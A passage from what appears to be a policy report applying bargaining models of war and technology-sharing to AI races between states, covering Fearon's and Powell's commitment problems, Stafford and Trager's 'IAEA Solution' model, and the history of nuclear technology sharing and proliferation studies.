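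The states never fight along the way because p(x) is continuous, so a small enough transfer changes the odds by an arbitrarily small amount. The proposer can therefore always find a demand that the responder is just willing to accept. It prefers this to war because war causes losses and the proposer keeps whatever peace saves. Peace also requires that the territory be divisible into small enough pieces and that neither state be risk-seeking.

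### How sensitive power is to the transfer

Whether the responder disappears or the two sides reach a stable division depends on how strongly extra land affects the odds of winning. Fearon measures this effect by b, the slope of p(x) around an even division. Another percentage point of territory adds half a percentage point to a state's chance of victory when b = 0.5, and one and a half points when b = 1.5. The table keeps the numbers from the example and changes only b.

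| Slope b | From an even division | From other divisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The proposer's share rises towards 60% and stays there | Nearly all lead to the same 60% |
| 1 | It rises by half a point a period until the responder has nothing | The same |
| 1.5 | It rises by growing amounts until the responder has nothing | Below 40%, the proposer itself shrinks almost to nothing |

When b is below 1, a state that gives up land loses strength more slowly than it loses land, so it becomes more willing to fight for what remains, and the concessions gradually stop. When b is above 1, each concession leaves the state less able to resist the next. Fearon shows that this contrast holds under most other bargaining procedures, not only when one side makes all the offers. A low b still leads to a rough balance, and a high b still leads to the near-elimination of whichever side starts out clearly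 weaker. When b is exactly 1, which side loses depends on the procedure.

A low slope is reassuring for a leader because a laggard that receives chips may ask for more, but its requests will eventually stop. With a high slope, each payment makes the next harder to refuse. But a leader can usually refuse a request for chips without starting a war, an advantage that the responder in Fearon's model lacks.

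### When a small transfer causes a jump

The peaceful result can fail if a small transfer greatly changes the odds of winning a war. Fearon's example is a river between two countries. Both are fairly safe as long as each holds its own bank, but a state that gains a foothold on the far side can quickly conquer the rest of the other country. The state asked to give up the foothold may prefer to fight at once. Both would do better if the state gaining the foothold could promise never to use its new advantage, but nobody would believe the promise. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break it.

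Even then, war requires the state making the demand to be dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight at the present odds than live with the present division for ever. An ally asking for data centres is not dissatisfied in this sense. If the leader fears that the payment would suddenly make the ally much stronger, the likely result is that the leader refuses to pay and the ally stays out of the joint project.

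In Fearon's version, any jump, however small, can lead to war between a dissatisfied state and its neighbour if they care enough about the future. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced this to the model's assumption that the losses from war fall in a single period, which makes them trivial to a very patient state beside an endless stream of benefits. Powell instead let war permanently destroy a fraction d of the benefits. The jump then has to be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. This threshold is about 11 percentage points if war would destroy 10% of what the states are dividing, and 25 points if it would destroy 20%. If war would destroy half, the threshold is 100 points, which no real jump could reach. As in Powell's earlier work on relative gains, an advantage is dangerous only if fighting to exploit it would destroy little enough.

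The same condition covers cases that look quite different, such as a war to stop a rival's economic rise or an attack to gain the advantage of striking first. Powell writes it as:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what each state could secure by force, and B is the value of everything they have to divide. The left side is the growth in the rising state's power over one period, and the right side is what the two states would save by not fighting. A settlement breaks down when the left side is larger, because the rising state can't credibly promise enough of its future gains to make up for the other's loss.

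The speed of a transfer therefore matters as well as its size. If war would destroy 20% of the benefits, a single transfer that moves the odds by 30 points exceeds the threshold, but three separate transfers of 10 points each stay below it. Repeated technology sharing relies on keeping each transfer below the threshold.

Powell also points out that most models of war leave out the cost of arming to keep the peace. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might itself drive the United States to war. A leading state that strengthens a rival has the same kind of expense on a smaller scale, since it must spend more every year to keep its margin, and it should count that spending as part of the cost of the payment.

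### Which shape fits AI?

Some writers on AI expect something close to a jump. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI may transform the foundations of economic and military power, and that a state could use it to dominate its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the extreme version, a "decisive strategic advantage" that would let one country get its way in every field indefinitely. They also note that a small lead in AI might compound into a large one. A country with better AI can use it to improve its AI faster, so compounding resembles a slope above 1.

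Fearon has more recently taken the other side, arguing in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even AI able to do most human work would not end nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other. It would not make a disarming first strike reliable, since nobody could test one under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks or change how it delivers its weapons. Nor would it provide a perfect defence. A state far ahead in AI and conventional arms still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the 1996 model, p(x) would therefore stay nearly flat between nuclear-armed states.

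Fearon's argument is convincing about invasion, but it does not cover threats and cyberattacks that stop short of invasion, and most of the allies a leader might pay have no nuclear weapons of their own. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, the fear that a rival is close to being able to launch one could prompt an attack. Similarly, a leader that wrongly believes a payment will cause a jump will still refuse to make it.

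The effect also depends on the form of the payment. A leader can supply chips by the rack and model access by the hour, so a smooth and fairly flat curve is a reasonable guess for most allies. Model weights are useful only as a full set, and a laggard that receives them moves from its own best system to the leader's in a day. Chips could also have a threshold, if a delivery gives a country with good engineers just enough to train its own frontier model. The jump is a serious possibility for payments like these and for any payment to a rival close behind the leader.

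### Giving capability up

A rising state whose future strength frightens its partner could give up some of that strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, added this option to a two-period model in which states bargain over territory, which they value for its own sake, and over resources that only affect who would win a war. As long as the states can trade those resources freely, they never fight, however large or fast the expected shift in power.

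*Negotiating Power*, a doctoral dissertation (Chadefaux 2009), gives an example of the problem that such a trade solves. A rising state has a one-in-three chance of winning a war in the first period and a three-in-four chance in the second. The territory is worth 1 per period. The state's declining neighbour has a discount factor of 0.9, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.2. The neighbour chooses to fight in the first period because doing so is worth about 1.07 to it. If the rising state instead handed over the whole territory for that period, the neighbour would get only 1.045 in total, because it would lose most of the land again in the second.

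If the rising state gives up enough weapons to hold its future chance of winning a war at 72% instead of 75%, handing over the whole territory for a period is worth 1.072 to the neighbour. A peaceful deal is then possible, though a hard one. If the rising state holds its chance at one in three, it has to hand over only about 65% of the land in the first period. The more capability it surrenders, the less it has to concede in other ways.

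When a laggard closes its own AI programme in return for AI capability, it gains capability from the payment and loses some from the closure. The leader should care about the difference. If both are worth five points in the odds of winning, the balance of power does not change. But a government can reopen a closed programme, particularly if its engineers have spent the intervening years working with the leader's models.

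States have traded capabilities before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped 15 warships and 11 unfinished ones to calm a naval race with Britain and Japan. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put French and German coal and steel production under a common authority. The authority could do little to compel a government, but its monitoring gave early warning of a breach, and Germany's economy could keep growing. Chadefaux also counts the partition of Poland in 1772, in which Austria received Polish land to make up for Russia's gains against Turkey. This side payment was itself a source of power, and it came at the expense of a country that had not agreed to it.

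Chadefaux lists several reasons why such trades can fail:

- A state can't hand back knowledge or experience. Chadefaux thinks this less serious than it sounds, because immaterial strengths mostly work in combination with material ones. If power depended equally on chips and know-how, multiplied together, a laggard that doubled its know-how could restore the balance by giving up half its chips.
- Some capabilities are indivisible, like a country's first nuclear weapon.
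- The two sides may value the future differently. A rising state that cares mostly about the present will not make large concessions now, even if its growth would repay them later.
- Capability given up to reassure one state also weakens a country against others. An ally that closes its AI programme to satisfy Washington has less to fall back on against China.
- Governments answer to people at home, and they change. In 1930 an attacker tried to kill Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he had signed a further naval agreement that many on the right saw as treason.

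The point about know-how is the most troublesome for AI. Chadefaux's reply holds as long as a country needs many chips to turn its knowledge into power, but it weakens as training and running a given model become cheaper.

### An illustration: a permanent and a revocable payment

Suppose a laggard's membership in a joint AI project is worth 8 per period to the leader. The two also have a continuing dispute over something worth 100 per period, such as market rules or regional influence. To persuade the laggard to join, the leader transfers capability that improves the laggard's bargaining position. Starting in the next period, this permanently shifts 5% of the disputed stake to the laggard. The discount factor is 0.9. These numbers are invented.

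If the laggard never leaves, the leader gains 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. It loses 5 a period from the second period onwards, which is worth 0.9 × 5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 today, so its net gain is 35. If the laggard leaves after one period, the leader has received only 8 and still loses 45, a net loss of 37. The leader breaks even only if the laggard stays for at least eight periods.

Now suppose the payment's effect ends when the laggard leaves, as it might if the laggard depended on machines the leader controls. The leader then loses 5 a period only while it is also gaining 8.

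| How long the laggard stays | Leader's net result, permanent payment | Leader's net result, revocable payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | −37 | +8 |
| 4 periods | −17.5 | +15.3 |
| 7 periods | −3.3 | +20.7 |
| 8 periods | +0.6 | +22.1 |
| For ever | +35 | +35 |

If the laggard stays forever, the two payments are worth the same to the leader. They differ only in what happens if it leaves, and the revocable payment never makes the leader worse off.

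Whether the payment is permanent or revocable also affects the laggard's reasons for staying. Suppose the laggard loses 3 a period as a member because it has closed its own programme. If the payment is permanent, the laggard receives its 5 whether it stays or leaves, so it gains 3 a period by leaving once the transfer is complete. If the payment is revocable, the laggard would lose 5 to gain 3 by leaving, so it stays, though it would have preferred a permanent payment.

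The revocable payment protects the leader only if its effect ends soon after the laggard leaves. A leader abandoned after the first period still comes out 3.5 ahead if the effect lasts one period after the departure, but ends up 0.55 behind if it lasts two, even though it cut off the supply on the day the laggard left. With AI, the effect is likely to outlast the supply, because a laggard that loses access to the leader's machines keeps the software it wrote and the engineers it trained while it had access.

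## Can sharing technology persuade a laggard to stay out of the race?

A revocable payment protects the leader if the laggard leaves the agreement, but the laggard needs protection too, because once it has closed its programme and fallen years behind, the leader could stop paying at no loss. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose avoiding this problem by having the leader share some of its research while the laggard gives up its own. Because the laggard keeps learning, it could always start racing again, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty contains a similar exchange.

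*The IAEA Solution* is a July 2022 draft marked preliminary, and GovAI's page for it shows no later version. Solving the model's equations for its two main examples gives the same answers as the draft.

### The moves and the deal

The model has two states, each with a stock of AI knowledge. The leader starts a few units ahead, and this difference is the gap. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
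2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals can misuse, and a failure hurts both states equally.
3. Any discovery at the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be.
4. If one state has more knowledge than the other, it can share as much of the difference as it likes.

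Each unit of knowledge earns an income every period, even after the race ends. If both states have the unit, they split the income equally, and if only the leader has it, the leader keeps everything. Sharing a unit therefore reduces the leader's income by exactly the amount the laggard gains. The state that reaches transformative AI first also receives a bonus in every later period, while the other state suffers a loss. Shared knowledge causes no new failures, because the leader has already tested it and fixed the problems.

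Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older unit, so its lead stays constant. If the leader has 10 units and the laggard 8, five more discoveries bring them to 15 and 13. Each of these discoveries raises both states' income by the same amount, so even a state that cares about relative gains, as in Grieco's formula, has no reason to object to it. But the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and it shares nothing when it makes that final discovery.

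No outside authority enforces this deal. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or if the laggard does any research, both states go back to racing and never cooperate again, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger. The leader keeps the deal because doing so ensures that it wins and prevents the failures the laggard would have caused. The laggard keeps it because it receives knowledge without paying for research.

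### Why the gap has to be the right size

A deal is sometimes easiest when the laggard is far behind. If ordinary AI knowledge earns little, research is worthwhile only for a state with a fair chance of winning, so a distant laggard drops out and the leader need not share anything with it. If knowledge earns somewhat more, the laggard would continue its research for the income alone, but the leader may still share technology to prevent damaging failures. Stafford and Trager call both outcomes the Hopeless Laggard effect.

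When the returns to knowledge are higher still, the laggard does research however far behind it is, and the leader will share technology only if it fears being overtaken. For sharing to prevent a race, the gap between them must be small enough to worry the leader but large enough to discourage the laggard. This is called the Goldilocks effect. If the returns are too high, no gap meets both conditions and the two states always race.

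Their main example of the Goldilocks effect uses these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a period of research produces a discovery | 40% |
| Chance that a frontier discovery is transformative AI | 10% |
| Income from one unit of knowledge, per period | 0.9 |
| Expected harm to each state from one state's failures, per period of research | 0.25 |
| Benefit of winning, per period | 1 |
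| Cost of losing, per period | 4 |
| Discount factor | 0.95 |

In Stafford and Trager's example, the leader would take 25 periods on average to reach transformative AI and would share nine units of technology on the way. Both sides accept the deal only if the gap between them is 2. At a gap of 1, the laggard prefers to race, and at 3 or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the two sides no longer agree at any gap.

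The next table, calculated from the model's rules, shows how much each side gains in present value by keeping the deal instead of breaking it. A deal can hold only if both numbers are positive.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard, losing costs 4 | Leader, losing costs 4 | Laggard, losing costs 1 | Leader, losing costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.3 | +2.5 | −1.2 |
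| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | +5.9 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | +7.8 | −1.9 |
| 4 | 12% | +7.8 | −1.3 | +8.9 | −2.1 |

The leader's numbers fall because of the choice it faces after a discovery. Sharing one unit lowers its payoff by 0.45 a period for ever, a loss worth 9 today. In return, it avoids the laggard's failures, which is worth about 2.8, and gains about 3.9 because the laggard learns slightly more slowly under the deal than it would from its own research. Only removing the danger of being overtaken can make up the remaining 2.3. Doing so is worth 3.1 to the leader at a gap of 2, which is enough, but only 1.7 at a gap of 3.

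This also explains why higher stakes can help. When the penalty for losing is only 1, the danger of being overtaken is worth about 1.0 to the leader even at a gap of 1, so it never shares. A higher penalty makes the leader willing to share with a laggard further behind. It also makes the laggard keener to race, but one far enough behind has so little chance of winning that it will still take the deal. If the penalty is high enough, some gaps suit both the leader and the laggard.

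In models without side payments, higher stakes only make racing more tempting. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that choose whether to speed up development at the expense of safety, and finds that a bigger advantage from being first makes them more likely to do so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that a smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier. In Stafford and Trager's model, fear of losing can also give the leader a reason to share technology in return for the laggard staying out.

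The newer models support the idea that a leader's restraint may not be enough by itself. Roussel and colleagues describe a case they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In its cautious equilibrium, a leader that has moved too far ahead of safety research pauses, but a follower always races until it catches up. Neither model includes an option for the leader to offer the laggard something in return for stopping.

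The Goldilocks effect also requires frequent discoveries and a low chance that any one of them is transformative. With the values above, once this chance exceeds about 37%, the laggard refuses however large or small the gap, because the race would probably end before the laggard had received much. So a government that expects transformative AI within one or two more breakthroughs has little reason to accept.

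### Cash and technology as payments

A leader could instead pay the laggard money to stay out. A single large payment fails if no court can enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments give the laggard a reason to comply, but the gap grows because the leader goes on making discoveries and the laggard does not.

Suppose the laggard would give up racing once it was five units behind, even if the leader shared nothing. When the gap reaches five, the leader can safely stop sharing technology. A laggard four units behind can foresee this and may prefer to race while it still has a chance. If so, the leader has no reason to share at a gap of four, since the laggard is about to race anyway. A laggard three units behind can foresee that too, and the same reasoning continues back to the first transfer. This is a commitment problem, because the leader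 cannot credibly promise to keep sharing technology with a laggard that has become harmless.

Sharing technology keeps the gap between leader and laggard constant, so the laggard is as dangerous in the twentieth period as in the first, and the leader has the same reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology works where cash fails when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far away. When discoveries are slow, cash can also work, because even a laggard one discovery away from losing its payments may expect to receive them for many more periods.

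In other cases, either both kinds of payment work or only cash does. Cash probably succeeds in some cases where technology fails because the leader can adjust the amount, while the technology deal requires it to give up exactly one unit for each discovery. Cash has another advantage in a world less predictable than the model, because a growing gap makes an unexpected event, such as a new government that wants to restart the national programme, less likely to cause a serious race.

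Stafford and Trager mention model access as another option but do not analyse it. By their reasoning, it should work more like cash than like shared research. A laggard that uses the leader's models through an API benefits from them but learns little about building its own, so its threat to resume racing weakens every year. Eventually the leader may have no reason to keep providing access.

The leader can cut off API access, which protects the leader but puts the laggard at risk if the leader breaks the deal. Sharing knowledge has the opposite effect, because the leader can't take it back. A laggard that understands this may ask for some know-how as well as API access, or for enough compensation to offset the risk.

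### When one side cannot check the other

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Two extensions drop this assumption, each for one side at a time.

In the Hidden Research extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving technology. Using its discoveries openly would reveal the research, and so would a failure. For some parameter values, the laggard gains from secret research, so the leader expects it to cheat and refuses to share. For others, the deal holds without monitoring, for instance when transformative AI is a long way off or failures are especially likely or damaging. The laggard may then prefer to stay honest even if it would never be caught, because it would be paying for research while the leader supplied knowledge for free.

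In the other extension, Hidden Discoveries, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader shares one unit on a fixed schedule, say every five periods. This can work if discoveries are neither too rare nor too common, their benefits are moderate, and each is unlikely to be transformative. But the gap no longer stays constant, and a leader that makes no progress for a long time may run out of units to share. The laggard can't tell this bad luck from cheating, so the deal collapses even though both sides have kept to it.

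Stafford and Trager also think a laggard need not worry much about discoveries the leader hides and does not use. Such discoveries bring the leader closer to transformative AI, but a laggard that joined the deal has already conceded that race. This is reasonable within the model, but a real laggard might want to know how close the leader is to transformative AI, because the payments stop once the leader gets there.

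Fudenberg and Koh conclude that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a related point about agreements between two blocs. If one side can abandon an agreement quickly, the other can respond at once by abandoning it too, so a quick exit may be less of a weakness than it looks. A technology deal depends on such quick responses, so hidden research is most dangerous when discoveries come fast.

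### How well the assumptions fit AI

In the model, the laggard can stop research for ten periods and then resume at full speed for the usual cost of 1. In reality, researchers find other jobs, chips become obsolete and suppliers find other customers. A national programme that has closed may need years to reopen, and a threat to resume racing in five years will not worry a leader that expects to win in three. The deal therefore works better if the laggard keeps a small research staff and its data centre. The leader may dislike this, since it would make it easier for the laggard to leave the deal.

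Stafford and Trager describe the exchange as sharing one kind of technology so that the laggard gives up another, but their model doesn't distinguish between the two. All knowledge lies on a single path, each discovery builds on the one before, and transformative AI is the discovery that crosses the threshold. Every shared unit therefore brings the laggard closer to it. This preserves the laggard's threat, but it also means that a laggard that left after nine shared units would be much more advanced than when it joined. The leader would keep its original lead over the laggard, but not over any third state that learned the same things from the laggard.

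Keeping the gap constant also requires a way to measure it. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or reveal agreed milestones on a schedule. If that date is always six months in the past, the lag in months stays the same, but six months of research may produce far more at the end of the deal than at the beginning. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the calendar lag (how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability) from the catch-up time (how long the leader could stop and stay ahead). When the compute available to each side keeps growing, the catch-up time also depends on the date. A deal that fixes one measure may therefore let the other change.

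Research is also hard to hand over in separate pieces. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on how states shared nuclear safety technology. The more complex the technology, the more closely the two sides had to work together and the more sensitive information each risked exposing. If the same is true of AI, a leader that meant to share one older method might have to show the laggard's engineers much of its current work.

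Assuming only two states leaves out several complications. A leader with five laggards could share the same unit with all of them, so adding recipients might take little extra effort, but each one would reduce the leader's exclusive income and could leak the technology. A laggard might also leave the deal to join a rival coalition, as the Oxford Martin memo proposes for mid-sized powers. Stafford and Trager list more players among the extensions they would like to see.

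The technology model leaves out war, which is its most serious omission for a leader worried about the balance of power. In the model, shared knowledge affects the two states' incomes but not who would win a conflict, and neither state can sabotage the other. As in Fearon's bargaining model, a laggard whose military improved with each unit of shared knowledge might demand more, such as two units per discovery or concessions on something unrelated to AI. The leader might then refuse a deal that it should accept under the technology model.

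The model also includes no benefits for the laggard after the race ends. The laggard suffers the harm of losing permanently, and neither state can make further moves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that rivals might agree beforehand to share the benefits, since a state would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of having everything. Such a promise would make the deal much better for the laggard. But the paper also notes that the winner has no incentive to share power once superintelligence exists, and by then the laggard's threat to resume racing is worthless.

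### When a laggard's catching up makes a race safer

Under the technology deal, the laggard always stays behind. A companion paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), examines whether that is the safest position for it, using a model of a race in which states decide when to deploy a dangerous technology. The paper is also a draft marked preliminary, dated November 2022, and Fudenberg and Koh still cited it as a 2022 paper in September 2026.

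Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which may rise over time. In every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by less than 1, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this reduction *enmity* because a state minds losing more if it fears or dislikes the winner.

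In one example, deploying the most powerful version of the technology causes a disaster 11% of the time, and deploying the version one step below it does so 1% of the time. A state at level 1 must accept the 11% risk to compete. At level 2, it could get the same performance at a 1% risk. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

Catching up can raise or lower the shared risk, depending mainly on enmity and on how well the laggard's inferior technology works. If enmity is moderate or the inferior technology is poor, the laggard waits while it is behind. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous because both states start to deploy. If enmity is high and the inferior technology is good enough, the laggard risks deploying it while behind. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk because the laggard can compete with a version it understands better. In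 this model, lower enmity sometimes reduces the risk and never increases it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives this idea some support. In the experiment, 338 people competed in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. This finding came from an exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor of unsafe choices. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment is at most a partial test.

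The theory implies that a leader who gives a laggard a little help could end up worse off than if it gave none. A laggard with no realistic chance of winning has little reason to gamble, but help that gives it a slim chance may give it one, and only further help would make it cautious again. Stafford and colleagues warn against turning this into a general rule for helping laggards. They think reducing enmity, or persuading both sides not to deploy the technology, may work better.

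Even sharing safety research can increase the risk of disaster. In an example with fairly low enmity and one state ahead, neither state deploys any version of the technology if the most powerful one has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If research lowers this chance to just under 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they can, and the overall risk rises. When enmity is higher, states are more likely to be deploying already despite the danger, so better safety is more likely to reduce the overall risk. A leader that wants to offer safety research therefore has more reason to worry about a small improvement, which may encourage a cautious laggard to deploy, than about a large one that makes deployment safe.

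## What happened when states shared nuclear technology?

Governments have used nuclear technology as a side payment since the 1950s, longer than they have used any other technology with military uses this way. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for bombs. Stafford and Trager had this precedent in mind when they modelled a leader sharing AI research with a laggard that stays out of the race.

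### Atoms for Peace

In his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the United Nations General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and *fissile material* (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to an international agency. The agency would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming.

Eisenhower's plan had a military purpose as well as the moral one that the Eisenhower Library stresses. NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes, describes the plan's original aim as reducing the threat from arsenals large enough to knock out most major American cities. The plan could do this because uranium held by an international agency could not go into Soviet bombs.

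Two days after the speech, Eisenhower reckoned in a diary entry, published as *Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower* (1953), that the United States could contribute two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. Suppose the Americans had 1,000 units and the Soviets 100. If each gave 50, the American advantage would rise from 10:1 to 19:1. If the Americans gave 150 and the Soviets 50, it would still rise to 17:1.

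The same arithmetic applies to a joint AI project that asks its members for equal numbers of chips. If a leader with 75 units of compute and a laggard with 5 each contribute 2, the leader's advantage in remaining compute grows from 15 to 1 to about 24 to 1. A laggard should therefore ask for contributions in proportion to each side's compute, or for a large say in how the pool is used.

The United States proposed an international stockpile of nuclear material as a way to shrink the Soviet Union's own stockpile. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first, and the international stockpile stayed small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 and became mainly an inspector and adviser. Meanwhile, the United States signed agreements with dozens of countries, offering research reactors, fuel and training, which taught nuclear engineering to less advanced states.

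### Was the Non-Proliferation Treaty a trade?

By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons to states without them. Many of those states objected to being permanently divided from the states that had nuclear weapons, and American intelligence had judged several of them capable of building a bomb within a decade. The two superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the revised version in June 1968.

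The treaty deals with technology mainly in Articles III and IV. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections to show that they are not diverting material to weapons, but the inspections must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV commits all members to facilitating "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

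The usual account is that the non-nuclear states gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology. The political scientist Dane Swango disputed this in 2014, arguing that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons and was willing to help some states outside the treaty. An ISSF forum on newer historical research also describes the bargain as a simple but powerful story that this research challenges. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of civilian help was essential to winning over the states that would have to forgo weapons. They point out that Swango also reports that those states demanded something in exchange.

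Both accounts can be right, because a promise may win support for a treaty without giving any particular state a reason to join. If a country could get an American reactor without signing, the reactor gave it no reason to sign. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. Gibbons, in *Supply to Deny* (2020), uses case studies to show that the offer then persuaded states to join, and names Indonesia, Japan and Egypt among those that joined partly to get Western technology. Similarly, an offer of AI capability would give a state a reason to join only if it could not get that capability without joining.

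Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty left it unclear what nuclear help suppliers owed other states. NuclearPolicy101 (2025) contrasts two readings. Under the permissive reading, a supplier may refuse help only once it is clearly established that the recipient will use it for weapons. The stricter reading requires that the help be non-explosive and declared peaceful, have a conceivable civilian use, and be open to international inspection. Iran relied on Article IV to justify acquiring technology that can make fissile material. An AI agreement that promised "access to advanced AI" could lead to a similar dispute over whether that meant a chatbot for ministries or the weights of the best model.

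### Did the help spread the bomb?

Political scientists have tested whether nuclear help led to weapons, and their answers depend heavily on what they counted as help. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) covers civilian cooperation of every kind, including training scientists. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) covers only *sensitive assistance*, which it defines as help designing a weapon, deliveries of weapons-grade material, or help building plants for enrichment or reprocessing (separating plutonium from used reactor fuel). *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) covers countries with power reactors, whoever supplied them.

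| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | More than 2,000 civilian agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 | Recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats |
| Kroenig | 156 countries between 1945 and 2000, including 12 that received sensitive assistance | Recipients had about eight times the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons |
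| Miller | About 6,200 yearly observations of countries between 1954 and 2000 | Countries with power reactors had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that chance could easily explain |

Kroenig's estimate is large but imprecise. Given its standard error, the true increase in risk could be anywhere from about twofold to 28-fold. Three of the twelve recipients (Israel, China and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The other eight, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt, have not acquired it.

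These comparisons could mislead if the states that got help were already the most likely to build a bomb. Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching recipients with non-recipients that were similar in wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. The estimated risk for recipients then rose to more than thirteen times that for non-recipients. But the matching did not account for how much each government wanted nuclear weapons. Another of Kroenig's comparisons is a better guide to the effect of the help itself, because it covers only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes. Among these, help multiplied the risk of success by about 4.4, with a plausible range from just over 1 to 17.

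Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* finds that states gave sensitive nuclear assistance when it would constrain an enemy and withheld it when it would threaten themselves. France built Israel a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant, transferred a weapon design and let Israeli observers watch French tests. China gave Pakistan a bomb design and weapons-grade uranium, and its technicians stayed until Pakistan's enrichment plant worked. Both suppliers deliberately assisted a weapons programme, rather than providing civilian technology that the recipient misused. These cases therefore show how much a willing supplier can speed up a weapons programme, but not how often a payment intended to prevent one will backfire.

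The selection problem may be worse for civilian help. In a separate study, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favoured allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if the supplier was a democracy, other democracies. A state that shares an enemy with its supplier has a reason to want the bomb even if nobody helps it. Miller also notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. An agreement may therefore sometimes indicate a government's interest in nuclear technology more than any help it received.

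In Miller's raw figures, countries that were operating or building a nuclear reactor had a 0.51% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, against 0.20% for other countries. But the higher figure comes from only four programme starts, and most of the difference disappeared once Miller allowed for wealth and industry. Industrial capacity alone multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by more than seven. In seven of Miller's nine models, countries with nuclear energy programmes were less likely to seek weapons, though none of the results was statistically significant. With so few cases, a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

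The historical cases are more persuasive than the regressions. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before it began to pursue nuclear weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted them. At least 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons, including several in dangerous regions.

Miller offers two explanations. Foreign suppliers and inspectors make a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Iraq and North Korea both made substantial progress towards weapons in secret without an energy programme. In 1983 the CIA saw no weapons programme in Iraq and thought any such programme would depend on a foreign reactor, but the Iraqis were soon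 working on uranium enrichment.

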